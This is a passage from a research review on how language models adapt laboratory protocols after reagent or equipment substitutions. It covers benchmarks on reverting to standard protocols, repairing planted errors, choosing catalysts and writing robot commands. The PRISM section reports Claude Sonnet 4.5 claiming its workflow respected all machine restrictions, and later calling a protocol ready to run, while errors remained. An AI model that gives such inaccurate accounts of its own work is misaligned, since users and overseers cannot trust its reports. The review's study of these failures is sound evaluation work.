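*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison with 5,383 pairs of cases. Each pair contains an ordinary case and a near-copy in which the key evidence has changed, so the correct diagnosis is different. The team measured how often a model that had diagnosed the ordinary case correctly gave the same diagnosis for the altered one. GPT-5 did so 51.9% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 43.0%.

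These percentages are closer to a reversion rate than the earlier test scores, because each model had shown that it could handle the ordinary case. They are probably too high for everyday substitutions. The team deliberately chose patients for whom two diseases were almost equally likely, and even on the ordinary cases GPT-5 was right only 54.3% of the time. The changed evidence is also just one symptom or test result among many, whereas a user who writes "we have no Taq" has said exactly what is different.

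In more than a third of GPT-5's errors, the model ignored the changed evidence completely. In others, it mentioned the evidence but analysed it too little or, least often, explained it away to keep the old diagnosis. If models make similar errors with protocols, they will more often overlook or drop a constraint than argue against it, so the user usually won't see an argument that could alert them to the problem.

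### The same test on 2026 models

Jang's team and Kim's team tested models that are now old, and the closest repeat on newer models uses riddles. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which needs no explanation.

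Nine models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones. The 100 people who took the test did better on the altered riddles, scoring 80.5% on them and 50.5% on the real ones. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 97.7% on the real riddles to 34.6% on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4 from 86.0% to 43.3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell only from 96.0% to 86.0%. About nine in ten of the models' errors on altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there.

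All nine models ran without extended thinking, so the results cannot show whether thinking now helps or hurts. *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions, provides some weak evidence that it helps. In its category for misleading default assumptions, the average score was 51.7%, but a Claude Opus model with thinking on scored 87%.

Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, switched thinking on and off under an explicit constraint, which makes the experiment more like a real substitution request. He asked two models for famous papers on computer science topics and told them to list only articles from peer-reviewed journals. This rule excludes much of the field's best-known work, which appears at conferences. GPT-5.2 broke the rule in 74.8% of its suggestions with thinking off and 13.2% with thinking turned up. For Gemini 3 Flash, the share fell from 66.0% to 26.0%.

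Thinking greatly reduced reversion in this experiment, but often seemed to increase it on ReasoningTrap. The models in this experiment are newer, and "journal articles only" is an easier condition to check than a subtle change to a puzzle.

The improvement came with an increase in other errors. Real conference papers presented as journal articles rose from 2.8% to 9.2% of suggestions for GPT-5.2 and from 4.4% to 10.0% for Gemini. Gemini also invented twice as many papers. Niimi's instructions probably made this worse, because they required a complete list and didn't give the models the option of saying they could think of too few suitable articles. The PCR equivalent would be an answer that avoids Taq but falsely claims that Q5 leaves the A overhang that TA cloning needs. An answer that openly returned to Taq would be better for users, because they could at least recognise the mistake.

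### What might cause it

The best-supported explanation is that language models learn by predicting text, and a standard protocol appears in that text far more often than any adaptation of it. Fascendini and colleagues tested this idea with riddles, giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the better it did on the original and the worse on the altered version. The analysis allowed for differences between models and between riddles, so weak models or hard riddles alone do not explain the result.

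Memorizing a riddle doesn't force a model to give the original answer when the riddle is altered. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could each reproduce 43% of the riddles almost exactly, but Gemini solved 86.0% of the altered versions and Claude solved 34.6%. The gap must come from how the companies built or trained the two models, but the study can't show which difference caused it.

One possible cause is that training rewards familiar solutions. Developers train reasoning models partly by rewarding correct final answers, often on maths problems with well-known methods. A model might learn to use the familiar method because it usually earns the reward, and keep using it even when a question includes an unusual condition. Jang and colleagues found some support for this when they compared Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, with five versions that other teams had trained further with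 rewards. All five had lower p-pass@1 scores than the original on the altered AIME problems.

The evidence is weaker than it sounds because some of the differences are small and, with a larger Qwen model, the result depends on the measure. Two versions with extra reasoning training had lower p-pass@1 scores than the original, but both got more of the altered AIME problems right overall. Jang and colleagues say they cannot tell which part of the training is responsible. A clean test would be to train the same model twice, changing only the rewards.

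Habits can also form within a conversation. Psychologists use the term "mental set" for people's tendency to keep using a method that has just solved several problems, even when an easier one would work. Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025), in *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, looked for this in GPT-4o and two Llama models using 12 short sums. Working through harder sums first did not generally make the models worse at the easy ones, and GPT-4o's score on those rose from two out of six to four. The team still concluded that mental sets were present, because the models took three steps instead of one when told to reason step by step. But a model that takes more steps is following that instruction, and six sums per condition are too few to settle much.

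*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) gives better evidence on this point. It includes a card-sorting test in which the rule changes partway through, and it measures how often a model keeps using the old rule. GPT-5 did so about 1% of the time or less and Gemini 3 Pro never did, but Grok 4.1 Fast did so 32% of the time on the easier version. So at least some models can drop a rule they have just learned, though a standard protocol that appeared thousands of times in their training data may be harder to set aside.

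Models might also lose track of a constraint in a long context. A protocol can run to several pages, so the sentence about the missing Taq may be thousands of words back when the model writes the last step. Long inputs can't explain the results on riddles and puzzles, many of which are only a sentence or two long, but the model's own thinking can also become a long text. The rising contamination ratio and the benefit of short budgets both fit this explanation. They fit other explanations equally well, such as that more thinking gives a model more chances to reinterpret the question. None of these experiments varied the distance between a constraint and the step it affects, so they don't show how much length matters in a real protocol.

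Models may also return to the standard protocol because they treat the restriction as the user's mistake. This is sometimes helpful, since people do make typos, and someone who asks how to measure three gallons with a three-gallon jug may well have miscopied a harder puzzle. In ReasoningTrap, hints that ruled out mistakes raised the scores, which suggests that this explains part of the problem. The results also suggest that it doesn't explain most of it, at least in Qwen3-32B. In the laboratory, a model has little reason to assume a mistake, because running out of an enzyme is ordinary and the model can ask the user if the request is unclear.

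The experiments show that models can return to the standard protocol when the question is short, and sometimes even when a hint has ruled out mistakes in the question. Neither long inputs nor reasonable doubt can therefore fully explain this. The experiments can't separate the effect of how often the standard protocol appears in training text from the effect of rewarding models for good answers, because the leading models' training includes both.

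Applying this evidence to laboratory protocols is an inference. In the puzzles, the change is hidden inside a familiar question, while a scientist usually states the constraint openly and has a good reason for it. Models should therefore revert less often in the laboratory. But unlike a puzzle, which needs only one answer, a protocol has many steps, and a model can return to the old reagent at any of them.

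The choice of substitute probably also matters. Q5 is a popular enzyme with its own widely repeated protocol, so a model that leaves the Taq protocol has another familiar one to follow. If models revert mainly because they have seen the standard protocol so often, they should revert most when a well-known protocol needs an obscure replacement, such as a polymerase from a small supplier with only one instruction sheet online.

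## Do models adjust the rest of the protocol after a substitution?

A model that proposes a substitute must also adjust the rest of the protocol to fit it, and current models do this unreliably. The closest evidence is a test of error correction in *LabCompiler* (2026), in which Li, Zhou and colleagues had seven models repair protocols that each contained one planted mistake. When the mistake made two distant steps contradict each other, Claude Opus 5 earned 56.2% of the available points and GPT-5.6 Sol earned 55.3%. But repairing someone else's mistake is a different task from making a substitution without introducing one, and no published test seems to measure how often models fail to adjust the other steps after an ordinary substitution.

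### How one change spreads

Spotting an unsuitable substitute and correcting the later steps that a workable one affects are different skills, and a model might have only one of them. Three everyday examples show how much each can involve.

Tris and phosphate-buffered saline (PBS) are both common buffers, and many steps work with either. Attaching a fluorescent dye to an antibody is often an exception. Many of these dyes react with amines, chemical groups that all proteins carry, and Tris is also an amine. With 50 mM Tris and 1 mg/ml antibody, about 7,500 Tris molecules compete with each antibody molecule for the dye. The solution still looks brightly coloured, so the problem shows only after a clean-up step removes the dyed Tris, or when cells stained with the antibody look dim under the microscope.

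If the antibody comes in Tris, the laboratory can move it into PBS first. This extra step changes the antibody's concentration, so the scientist has to measure it again before working out how much dye to add. Deleting Tris from the whole protocol would be a mistake, because many labelling protocols add it at the end to use up leftover dye.

EDTA binds metal ions such as magnesium. Laboratories often store DNA in a solution called TE, which contains 1 mM EDTA, because the enzymes that break down DNA need magnesium. PCR enzymes need it too, so adding too much TE can interfere with the reaction. Adding 1 µl of DNA in TE to a 50 µl PCR gives 0.02 mM EDTA, which is negligible compared with 1.5 mM magnesium. If the DNA is dilute and the reaction needs 20 µl of it, the EDTA reaches 0.4 mM and binds about as much magnesium. The nucleotides can bind another 0.8 mM, so the EDTA lowers free magnesium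 from roughly 0.7 mM to 0.3 mM. Replacing 0.4 µl of the water with extra 50 mM magnesium stock makes up the loss. A model that warned against TE in every PCR would lead some users to purify their DNA unnecessarily.

In the last example, the substitute is suitable, but almost every later step changes. An ELISA measures a protein in the wells of a plastic plate. It often ends with an antibody carrying an enzyme that turns a colourless chemical coloured. Suppose the laboratory has run out of the antibody linked to horseradish peroxidase but has the same antibody linked to alkaline phosphatase. A typical protocol would change as follows.

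| Later step | Peroxidase | Alkaline phosphatase |
|---|---|---|
| Last washes | PBS works | Tris-buffered saline, because phosphate slows the enzyme |
| Colour reagent | TMB | pNPP |
| Stop solution | Acid | Sodium hydroxide |
| Plate reader setting | 450 nm | 405 nm |

The antibody's dilution and the time allowed for the colour to develop also need checking. If a model changes only the name of the antibody, the plate stays clear, because alkaline phosphatase does not act on TMB. If the model also changes the colour reagent but keeps the PBS washes, the plate may still turn yellow, but more weakly than it should, and the user could conclude that the samples contain little protein.

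### A test with planted mistakes

Li and colleagues began with sound protocols and put one mistake, called a seeded error, into each. The protocols came from SciRecipe, a collection that Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2025) assembled for *Unleashing Scientific Reasoning for Bio-experimental Protocol Generation via Structured Component-based Reward Mechanism* from public sources such as Nature Protocols and Protocols.io. The main test contains 2,000 protocols, with 500 for each type of error:

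- *Replaced parameter or reagent:* an incompatible value or chemical takes the place of the right one. For example, an incubation at 37°C becomes one at 4°C.
- *Contradiction between steps:* a later step no longer matches an earlier one, as when the protocol prepares one number of samples but uses reagents for another.
- *Deleted step:* an operation that later steps rely on is missing, such as stopping a labelling reaction before washing the cells.
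- *Vague instruction:* "500 µl of PBS" becomes "an appropriate amount of buffer".

Automated checks confirmed that each protocol contained one error of the intended type, and five PhD biologists reviewed a fifth of the protocols.

The team measured accuracy and repair quality. Accuracy is the share of protocols for which a model named the right type of error, so random guessing among the four types would give 25%. For the repair score, two model graders, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each gave the corrected protocol 2 points for a complete repair, 1 for a repair with a minor omission or inaccuracy, and 0 if the error remained or the repair introduced a serious new one. The team averaged the two marks and converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

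The table includes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, because it also helps with the results on natural errors. Accuracy is in percent.

| Seeded error | Opus 5 accuracy | Opus 5 repair | GPT-5.6 Sol accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol repair | DeepSeek accuracy | DeepSeek repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced parameter or reagent | 79.4 | 61.2 | 72.6 | 52.6 | 49.0 | 35.0 |
| Contradiction between steps | 54.4 | 56.2 | 48.4 | 55.3 | 47.4 | 47.7 |
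| Deleted step | 78.4 | 38.9 | 79.6 | 39.0 | 69.8 | 37.3 |
| Vague instruction | 47.4 | 25.3 | 48.2 | 26.8 | 37.0 | 23.7 |

The repair score gives partial credit, so, like the BenchBench-Protocol score, it isn't the percentage of protocols that work. If the two graders always agreed, Opus 5 could have scored 61.2 by repairing 61% of the protocols completely and failing on the rest, or by repairing 22% completely and earning half credit on the rest. The paper doesn't say which is closer to the truth.

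The scores look fairly trustworthy. Eight biologists checked 30% of the responses, with two of them marking each one independently. They didn't know which model had written a response or what score the graders had given it. Across the audited tasks, the biologists' average stayed within two points of the graders' average, though the two groups could still have disagreed about individual answers.

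Planted errors may differ from the mistakes people actually make, so the team collected 259 protocols from iGEM, a synthetic biology competition for student teams, and had experts find and correct a natural error in each. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named the error type in 43.6% of these protocols, compared with an average of 50.8% on the planted errors, but its repair score was slightly higher (39.5 compared with 35.9). The planted errors therefore don't seem to have been unusually hard to repair, at least for this model. The two sets may contain different mixtures of error types, so a closer comparison would be risky.

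### What the scores mean for a real substitution

The score for the replaced-item category is hard to apply to substitution, although the category seems the closest match, because it combines reagents with parameters such as temperature and the team doesn't report them separately. A model could score 79.4% by catching nearly every wrong temperature while missing many wrong reagents.

The larger problem is that the correct repair usually restores the original item. That makes sense when someone has planted a mistake, but it would be a reversion in a laboratory that has run out of the original reagent. The protocols are also public, so a model may have seen the originals in training and could earn points by remembering them. The habit of restoring the original, which makes models ignore a constraint, could therefore raise their scores on this part of the test.

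Contradictions between steps resemble propagation failure more closely, because a half-finished substitution also leaves two parts of a protocol that don't fit together. All seven models were worse at naming these errors than at naming replaced items, with Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each scoring about 25 points lower. But every model except Opus 5 had higher repair scores on contradictions than on replaced items.

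A likely explanation is that the right answer is still in the text. The team made these errors by changing a later mention of something an earlier step had established, so a model that spots the contradiction can often copy the correct amount from the earlier step. A real substitution seldom leaves the answer in the text. If a protocol uses Q5 and extends for three minutes, no sentence contradicts another, and the model needs to know how fast Q5 works to judge whether the time is right.

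The low accuracy on contradictions may also exaggerate the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol's repair score was 6.9 points higher than its accuracy, so it must have earned at least partial credit on about 7% of these protocols after naming the wrong type of error. A wrong amount in a late step could reasonably count as a replaced parameter. The label also doesn't matter to a user who gets a working protocol.

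The result for deleted steps is more worrying. The two leading models recognised nearly 80% of these errors but earned only about 39 points for repairing them. Some substitutions require adding a step in the same way. For example, an antibody that arrives in Tris requires a buffer change that the original protocol doesn't include. The low repair scores on vague instructions are partly unfair, because nobody can recover "500 µl" from "an appropriate amount" with certainty, and asking the user would often be the best reply.

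All these results come from models editing protocols that contained an error. This gave the models a reason to look for one, and the test doesn't show how often they would "correct" a sound protocol. A model making its own substitution gets no such hint, but it can start from the known change and trace the consequences, while the models in this test had to search the whole protocol. The scores could therefore overstate or understate how well models handle an ordinary substitution. Still, they make it unsafe to assume that a model will find and fix the errors left in its first draft.

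Models look better on multiple-choice tests because picking the right correction from a short list is much easier than writing it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 80% of the questions correctly on ProtocolQA, an older set of 108 questions about faulty protocols, but its average repair score on the planted errors was only 35.9.

### Choosing a substitute that works

Models are better at rejecting an obviously bad substitute than at choosing between two plausible ones. The clearest evidence comes from chemistry. Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) used unpublished results from their company's laboratory for *onepot-Bench 0*, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

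One part of the test closely resembles a reagent swap. It used 95 pairs of Suzuki–Miyaura couplings, a common reaction for joining two carbon-based molecules. The two reactions in each pair differed only in their catalyst, the substance that speeds up the reaction, and only one had worked. Twelve models had to pick the catalyst more likely to work, and none did significantly better than chance. With 95 pairs, a model would need to get about 60% right to reach significance, so the test could have missed a small amount of skill, but not the reliability a chemist needs.

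The same models also had to predict whether each of 640 reactions had worked, given the starting materials, catalyst, solvent, temperature and time. Half of the reactions had succeeded. Claude Opus 5 was right 65% of the time at best and GPT-5.6 Sol 52%. A simple statistical model reached 76%, but it had the advantage of being trained by the company on its own data. More time to reason did not help the language models, and Opus 5's score fell from 65% at low effort to 62% at high effort.

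Most of the models outside the Claude family predicted too often that a reaction would succeed. This bias is a problem for substitution, because a model that predicts success for nearly every reaction will approve nearly any replacement.

These results differ from the 79.4% accuracy that Opus 5 achieved on replaced items in protocols, probably because the studies used different kinds of alternatives. Li and colleagues chose replacements that were clearly incompatible, such as an incubation at 4°C instead of 37°C. Wang and colleagues compared catalysts that a chemist might reasonably have tried, and chemists themselves often have to settle such questions by experiment. Guides to protein labelling cover the problem of Tris and amine-reactive dyes, so a good model should catch it. Predicting whether an unfamiliar polymerase will copy a difficult piece of DNA is more like the catalyst question.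 Wang and colleagues work for a company that is building an automated chemistry laboratory, and they conclude that models need private experimental data, which such a laboratory produces. Their result may still be right, but this commercial interest is a reason to want another group to repeat the work.

*ChemReason-Bench* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested procedures more directly, with 7,306 tasks built from 500 organic reactions. The tasks include judging whether a step is feasible, judging whether its conditions are reasonable and filling in a missing step. According to *Can Large Language Models Design Chemical Synthesis?*, a summary by Data Party THU, GPT-5.2 had the best overall score, 70.3, but scored only 51.7 on filling in a missing step, the hardest of the six task types. GPT-5.2 is now an old model, and the strict answer format probably lowered its score somewhat. Still,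 the pattern is much like the one for deleted steps, where newer models recognised a gap more reliably than they filled it.

A correct choice of substitute doesn't prove that a model understands the consequences. In *From Answers to States*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2026) had models write out the intermediate steps of chemistry problems and checked those steps with fixed rules. Models sometimes reached the right answer through steps that failed the checks. Such errors matter more in a protocol than they might in an exam, because a protocol consists of its intermediate steps. Kumar, Kumar and Lagun (2026), in *Large language models transform organic synthesis from reaction prediction to automation*, write that good results on known reactions don't show that a model can cope when the conditions change, which a substitution requires it to do.

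### Arithmetic, buffers and timing

Arithmetic is no longer the main weakness. In another part of *onepot-Bench 0*, models had to calculate the molecular weights of 100 compounds without a calculator or other tools. At high effort, Claude Opus 5 came within 1% on all 100 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 99. Even at low effort, they got 95 and 96. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model, got only 23, so a user with a cheap model should still check its arithmetic.

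Models that can calculate may still set up the wrong calculation. OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind got 99 of the 100 molecular weights right, despite its low pass rate on the numerical tasks in *LifeSciBench*. Strict marking may explain part of that gap, but the rest probably comes from errors in choosing which numbers to put in the formula. For example, a model could multiply correctly and still prepare magnesium chloride at about half strength because it used the anhydrous molecular weight when the bottle held the hexahydrate.

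Earlier models had trouble with volumes in complete protocols. In *PRISM* (2026), five models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, wrote instructions for a pipetting robot. The grading criteria included correct volumes, and the results were mixed.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) describes an encouraging case involving a buffer. An AI system reviewed experiments on aptamers, short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a target. It identified a mismatch in potassium: the laboratory's PBS contained 4.5 mM, whereas scientists had originally selected an aptamer for the protein thrombin in 25 to 100 mM potassium chloride. The system proposed adding 20 mM potassium chloride. People can miss this kind of dependency because PBS is so ordinary that few would think to question it.

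The advice was good but not flawless. The addition would bring the potassium to 24.5 mM, just below the original range. The system also suggested replacing potassium and sodium with lithium in some rounds to unfold structures called G-quadruplexes. The thrombin aptamer is a G-quadruplex that potassium helps hold together, so the two suggestions would conflict in the same tube. The laboratory kept its buffer unchanged for all three rounds, so it tested neither suggestion.

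Timing has the least separate evidence. The replaced-item category in Li and colleagues' test and the questions about conditions in *ChemReason-Bench* both combine times with temperatures. Sivakumar and colleagues wrote the BenchBench-Protocol rubrics around the specific things each change affects later in the protocol, but they don't report separate scores for times, concentrations and buffers.

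### Why a distant step is easy to miss

Protocols rarely explain how their steps depend on one another. An author who writes "extend for three minutes" doesn't usually add "because Taq copies about a kilobase a minute and this fragment is 3 kb long". An experienced biologist fills in the reason without thinking, but a reader who doesn't has no cue to change the extension time when the enzyme changes.

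*Amplification at Equilibrium* (2026), a paper on DNA circuits, contains a typical example of an unexplained buffer choice. The team dissolved its DNA in TE, which contains EDTA, and then mixed the strands in a buffer of Tris and acetic acid "without EDTA". TAE is a common ready-made buffer with the same amounts of Tris and acetic acid plus some EDTA. If a laboratory wanted to use TAE instead, neither a person nor a model could tell from the recipe whether the extra EDTA would matter.

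Models can miss the link between two concentrations when the text gives it in only one place. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) describes how o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, checked a materials science paper for errors. The model wrongly reported a contradiction because the paper gave the best concentration of an acid as 0.006 to 0.016 M but used 0.2 M in every procedure. The 0.2 M figure was the acid's concentration before mixing, and the lower figures were for the final mixture. The two agree if the acid is diluted about 12 to 33 times. The testers think o3 went wrong because the materials science paper mentioned the final concentration only once and never showed the calculation.

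This contradiction was a false alarm, although the paper had real errors elsewhere. The example is not a faulty substitution, and o3 is an old model, but the same misunderstanding could easily spoil an adapted protocol. A model that confused the stock concentration with the final concentration could change the stock concentration and leave the final one alone, or try to correct a volume that was already right.

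Mistakes of this kind are also hard to see on a read-through, because each step makes sense by itself. "Wash three times with PBS" and "add the alkaline phosphatase antibody" are both reasonable instructions, and the problem appears only when someone considers them together. *From Prompts to Protocols* reports that when its laboratory agent made assumptions instead of asking, the resulting protocols were similarly "structurally valid but semantically imprecise". Li and colleagues deliberately built the same difficulty into their contradictions by keeping each altered step plausible on its own.

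Some propagation failures could also be small reversions to the standard protocol. Three minutes is a very common extension time for a 3 kb fragment, and PBS is a very common wash, so a model might change the step the user asked about and then return to the standard protocol a few lines later. Nobody appears to have tested this on protocols.

If unstated links are the main obstacle, writing them down should help. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that kept a running record of containers, liquids and volumes instead of relying on the text alone. The agent had to bring four dyes to set strengths in troughs that held 15.7 ml each, with a target volume of 12 ml. Before starting, it worked out that it needed to measure the stocks first and could not just add water until each colour was right. Each trough had room to dilute 12 ml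 by a factor of only about 1.3, and the strength of the stocks was more uncertain than that. No instruction linked the strength of a dye to the size of a trough, but the agent could work out the link with a simple calculation from its record. One success doesn't show how often such a record would help, and a scientist asking a chatbot for an adapted protocol will usually not have one.

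## What goes wrong when the equipment changes?

Models that get the biology of an adapted protocol right can still give a machine impossible instructions. In *PRISM*, a study from Argonne National Laboratory and the University of Chicago, six models turned one PCR plan into commands for a robotic laboratory. Five of them told the robot arm to put the plate into a thermocycler with its lid closed. Those models date from 2025, but newer ones also make mistakes with equipment. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 to choose which machine or person should carry out each part of a protocol, both were right about 63% of the time.

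### What a machine adds to a protocol

A protocol lists most of the values that a laboratory needs to check when it swaps one enzyme for another, such as the extension time, but it may not mention what to check when the laboratory swaps a machine. An author who writes "put the plate in the thermocycler" doesn't mention opening the lid, because any reader would do so. An author with a fast centrifuge gives the speed but has no reason to warn that slower centrifuges can't reach it.

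A machine's limits can also force changes to the chemistry. Suppose a protocol calls for 0.5 µl of a 10 µM primer in a 20 µl PCR, for a final concentration of 0.25 µM. The laboratory wants to use a pipetting robot that is inaccurate below 5 µl, the limit the Argonne team set for its own robot. Making the whole reaction ten times larger would bring the primer up to 5 µl, but the reaction would then be 200 µl, and the team's plates hold only 100 µl per well.

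A better solution is to double the reaction to 40 µl and dilute the primer stock to 2 µM. Then 5 µl of primer gives 2 × 5 / 40 = 0.25 µM, as before. The new protocol needs an extra dilution step for each primer and less water in each reaction, although the experiment hasn't changed. Nothing in the original protocol would prompt a model to make these changes, so the model has to start from the robot's limits and work backwards.

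### A PCR for a laboratory that can't run gels

Scientists often check a PCR by running the product through a gel, which separates DNA by length. Argonne's automated laboratory has no equipment for handling gels, so the team used Luna, a ready-made PCR mix from NEB. Luna contains a dye that glows when it binds to the copied DNA, and the team measured the glow in a plate reader.

This substitution affects both the steps and what the result means. A seal covers the plate while it heats, and a machine has to peel it off before the reading. The glow shows that DNA has built up but not how long the pieces are, so the experiment depends more on its control wells, which contain no template and should stay dark.

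The team chose the substitute and left the models to work out the steps. It gave them a detailed set of instructions, which specified the volumes and wells, and an open-ended set, which gave the goal, the layout of the robot's deck and the total reaction volume. With the open-ended set, the models had to calculate the rest. Each model planned the experiment once alone and once as a group of agents, which were copies of itself with separate jobs such as looking up the procedure, writing the plan and criticising it.

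Plans based on the detailed instructions had to meet six criteria: the right wells, the right volumes, the right reagents in test and control wells, a suitable pipette, a set sentence format and exactly three thermocycling steps. The open-ended plans had to meet eight, including leaving enough space between test and control wells and staying within the volume limits. The table shows how many criteria each plan met.

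| Model | Detailed, alone (of 6) | Detailed, group (of 6) | Open-ended, alone (of 8) | Open-ended, group (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

*PRISM* reports these results as F1 scores, which make them look better. A plan that meets four of the six criteria, or 67%, gets 0.80.

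Models did much worse when they had to work out the numbers themselves. Only one of the ten detailed plans had wrong volumes, compared with seven of the ten open-ended ones. All ten detailed plans used pipettes properly, but seven of the open-ended plans did not. Scientists who ask a chatbot to adapt a protocol to a new machine are usually closer to the open-ended case, because they want help working out the new volumes.

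Other failures matter less. Every model except GPT-5 broke the sentence format in all four set-ups, which would hardly bother a human reader. With up to three revisions allowed, GPT-5 reached a correct plan in every set-up, Opus 4.1 in one, and the other three models in none. But the team says it counted some plans as unfinished because of minor format faults, so this result makes the models look worse than they were.

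Revision sometimes made protocols worse. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash added redundant steps, changed correct actions, or increased volumes to impractical levels, similar to the 200 µl reaction in the primer example.

The team's scores don't support its conclusion that splitting the work among agents helped most of the models other than GPT-5. Across the eight comparisons for those four models, the group version did better twice, worse five times and the same once. The group approach may suit longer procedures better. The team also tried Cell Painting, which stains several parts of a cell with different dyes. It found that models working alone often left out reagents or put steps in the wrong order, while the group version was consistent. A biologist reviewed those plans, but the paper gives no scores for them.

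### Were the wrong thermocycling steps standard ones?

Thirteen of the 20 plans failed to include exactly three thermocycling steps. Eight of the ten plans with open-ended instructions failed, compared with five of the ten with detailed ones. If the models had added steps from the usual program for this kind of PCR, these failures would be real laboratory examples of reversion, which are scarce.

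*Supplementary Information for PRISM* (2026) doesn't settle the question, because it includes the instructions given to the models but none of the plans they wrote at this stage. The extra step could have been a melt curve, a slow heating step that often follows this type of PCR. That would be a reversion, because the detailed instructions excluded it. But a model might also have listed the temperatures within each cycle as separate steps, which would be a difference in counting.

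The instructions may have caused some of the confusion, because "three steps" could also refer to denaturation, annealing and extension, the three steps within a PCR cycle. But the open-ended instructions for the group version defined the steps as an initial step, a cycling step and a final step, and four of the five models still got it wrong, so ambiguous wording is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

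The people who wrote the detailed versions of the instructions also mistakenly asked for an absorbance reading, which measures how much light a sample blocks, although the new method depends on fluorescence. The mistake probably did no harm, because the plate reader ran a stored program and the team reported its results in fluorescence units. Claude Sonnet 4.5 received the same wording at the next stage and didn't question it in the answer printed in the supplement.

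### Closed lids

At the next stage, the models turned a plan in plain English into commands for the robots. A step such as "seal the plate" becomes several commands, because the arm has to fetch the plate, carry it to the sealer and sometimes rotate it on the way. The full PCR workflow took 18 commands. A simulation of the laboratory then ran the commands and stopped whenever two objects collided or a plate was missing.

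GPT-5 made no errors. The other five models failed to open the thermocycler, and later the plate reader, before inserting the plate. The robot would have pushed the plate into a closed machine, which could ruin the experiment and damage the equipment.

According to the *Supplementary Information for PRISM*, the instructions stated that both machines must be open before a plate goes in, and the models broke this rule. The Argonne team describes the error as a failure to anticipate that some machines need an extra operation, but the models didn't have to anticipate a requirement they had been given.

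Four of the five included the missing commands, but in the wrong place. Sonnet 4.5, for example, inserted the plate, opened the lid, closed it again and started the program. Its answer ended with the claim that the workflow followed all the machines' restrictions, such as opening and closing lids. Opus 4.1 never opened either lid before inserting the plate. Its version is arguably more sensible, because it would have worked if both lids had been open at the start, and the instructions didn't specify whether they were.

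The simulation sent each error back to the model as a short message, such as a report that the plate had collided with the thermocycler. Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected both the thermocycler lid and the same mistake with the plate reader, so their second attempts succeeded. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected only the lid mentioned in the message and needed a third attempt. Anyone who corrects a model's protocol by hand should therefore check for the same mistake elsewhere.

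Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the weakest of the six, misread the first message and introduced new errors. Its third attempt passed the simulation but still left the seal on the plate during the reading. The simulation covers movements and collisions but not liquids or chemistry, so a researcher had to point out the mistake. The models did much better on Cell Painting, where all six wrote correct commands on the first attempt. That workflow used fewer kinds of robot, so there was less to coordinate.

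The team then ran a PCR protocol from the system on the real robots. The wells with template glowed strongly, the control wells stayed dark, and the readings were consistent with those a scientist obtained by hand. This shows that the redesigned experiment works, at least after a simulation and a biologist have checked it.

### A model reviews its own plan

The Argonne team also tested whether a model could find such errors without the simulation. The team gave Sonnet 4.5 a plan that sent two plates through the PCR workflow one after the other and left both in the plate reader, which has room for one. Sonnet 4.5 turned the plan into commands without flagging the problem. It also left out the commands to open the lids and gave mismatched plate orientations that would have caused a collision.

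When the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to look for mistakes, it found that two plates couldn't share the reader and moved the first one to the exchange deck, a platform where the arm sets plates down to turn them. But the second plate needed that platform too. The model found this conflict in a second review and moved the first plate back to where it had started. After a final review, it described the protocol as correct and ready to run, although both lids were still closed and the orientations were still wrong.

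The model was good at reasoning about where the plates were, and even caught a problem that its own correction had caused. It missed errors that it could have found by comparing each command with a short list of rules. One possible reason is that two plates in one place is a conflict within the plan, while the plan doesn't state that a lid is closed, so the reader has to keep track of it. This was one case with one model, in a scenario that the team had made difficult on purpose, so it can't show how often self-review fails. It does show that a model's claim to have checked its work is weak evidence that a machine can carry out the plan.

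### Choosing the right machine, or a person

Li and colleagues tested newer models with far more equipment, a laboratory of 45 devices. Biologists divided 100 protocols into 643 units of work, each a group of actions that belong together, such as adding a liquid and mixing it. They marked 376 units for automation and 267 for a person. The models had to assign each unit to automation or a person and write code for the automated ones.

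The table gives the results out of 100. DeepSeek-V4-Pro appears twice, once working directly and once inside LabCompiler, the team's own system.

| | Right machine or person | Automated units with working code | Faithfulness of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.2 | 48.2 | 42.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.6 | 50.4 | 46.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 47.7 | 29.4 | 25.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro in LabCompiler | 74.7 | 63.3 | 53.8 |

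The 63% for the two leading models is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that sent every unit to a person would have been right about 42% of the time. But some of the mistakes, such as giving a person a job that a robot could have done, would waste time without spoiling the experiment. These lower the score as much as choosing a machine that can't do the work.

In the second column, the team counted every unit that should have been automated. A unit succeeded only if the model wrote code that respected the device's limits and passed a simulation where one was available, so a unit that a model wrongly gave to a person counts as a failure. The share of written code that passed must therefore be at least somewhat higher than 50%.

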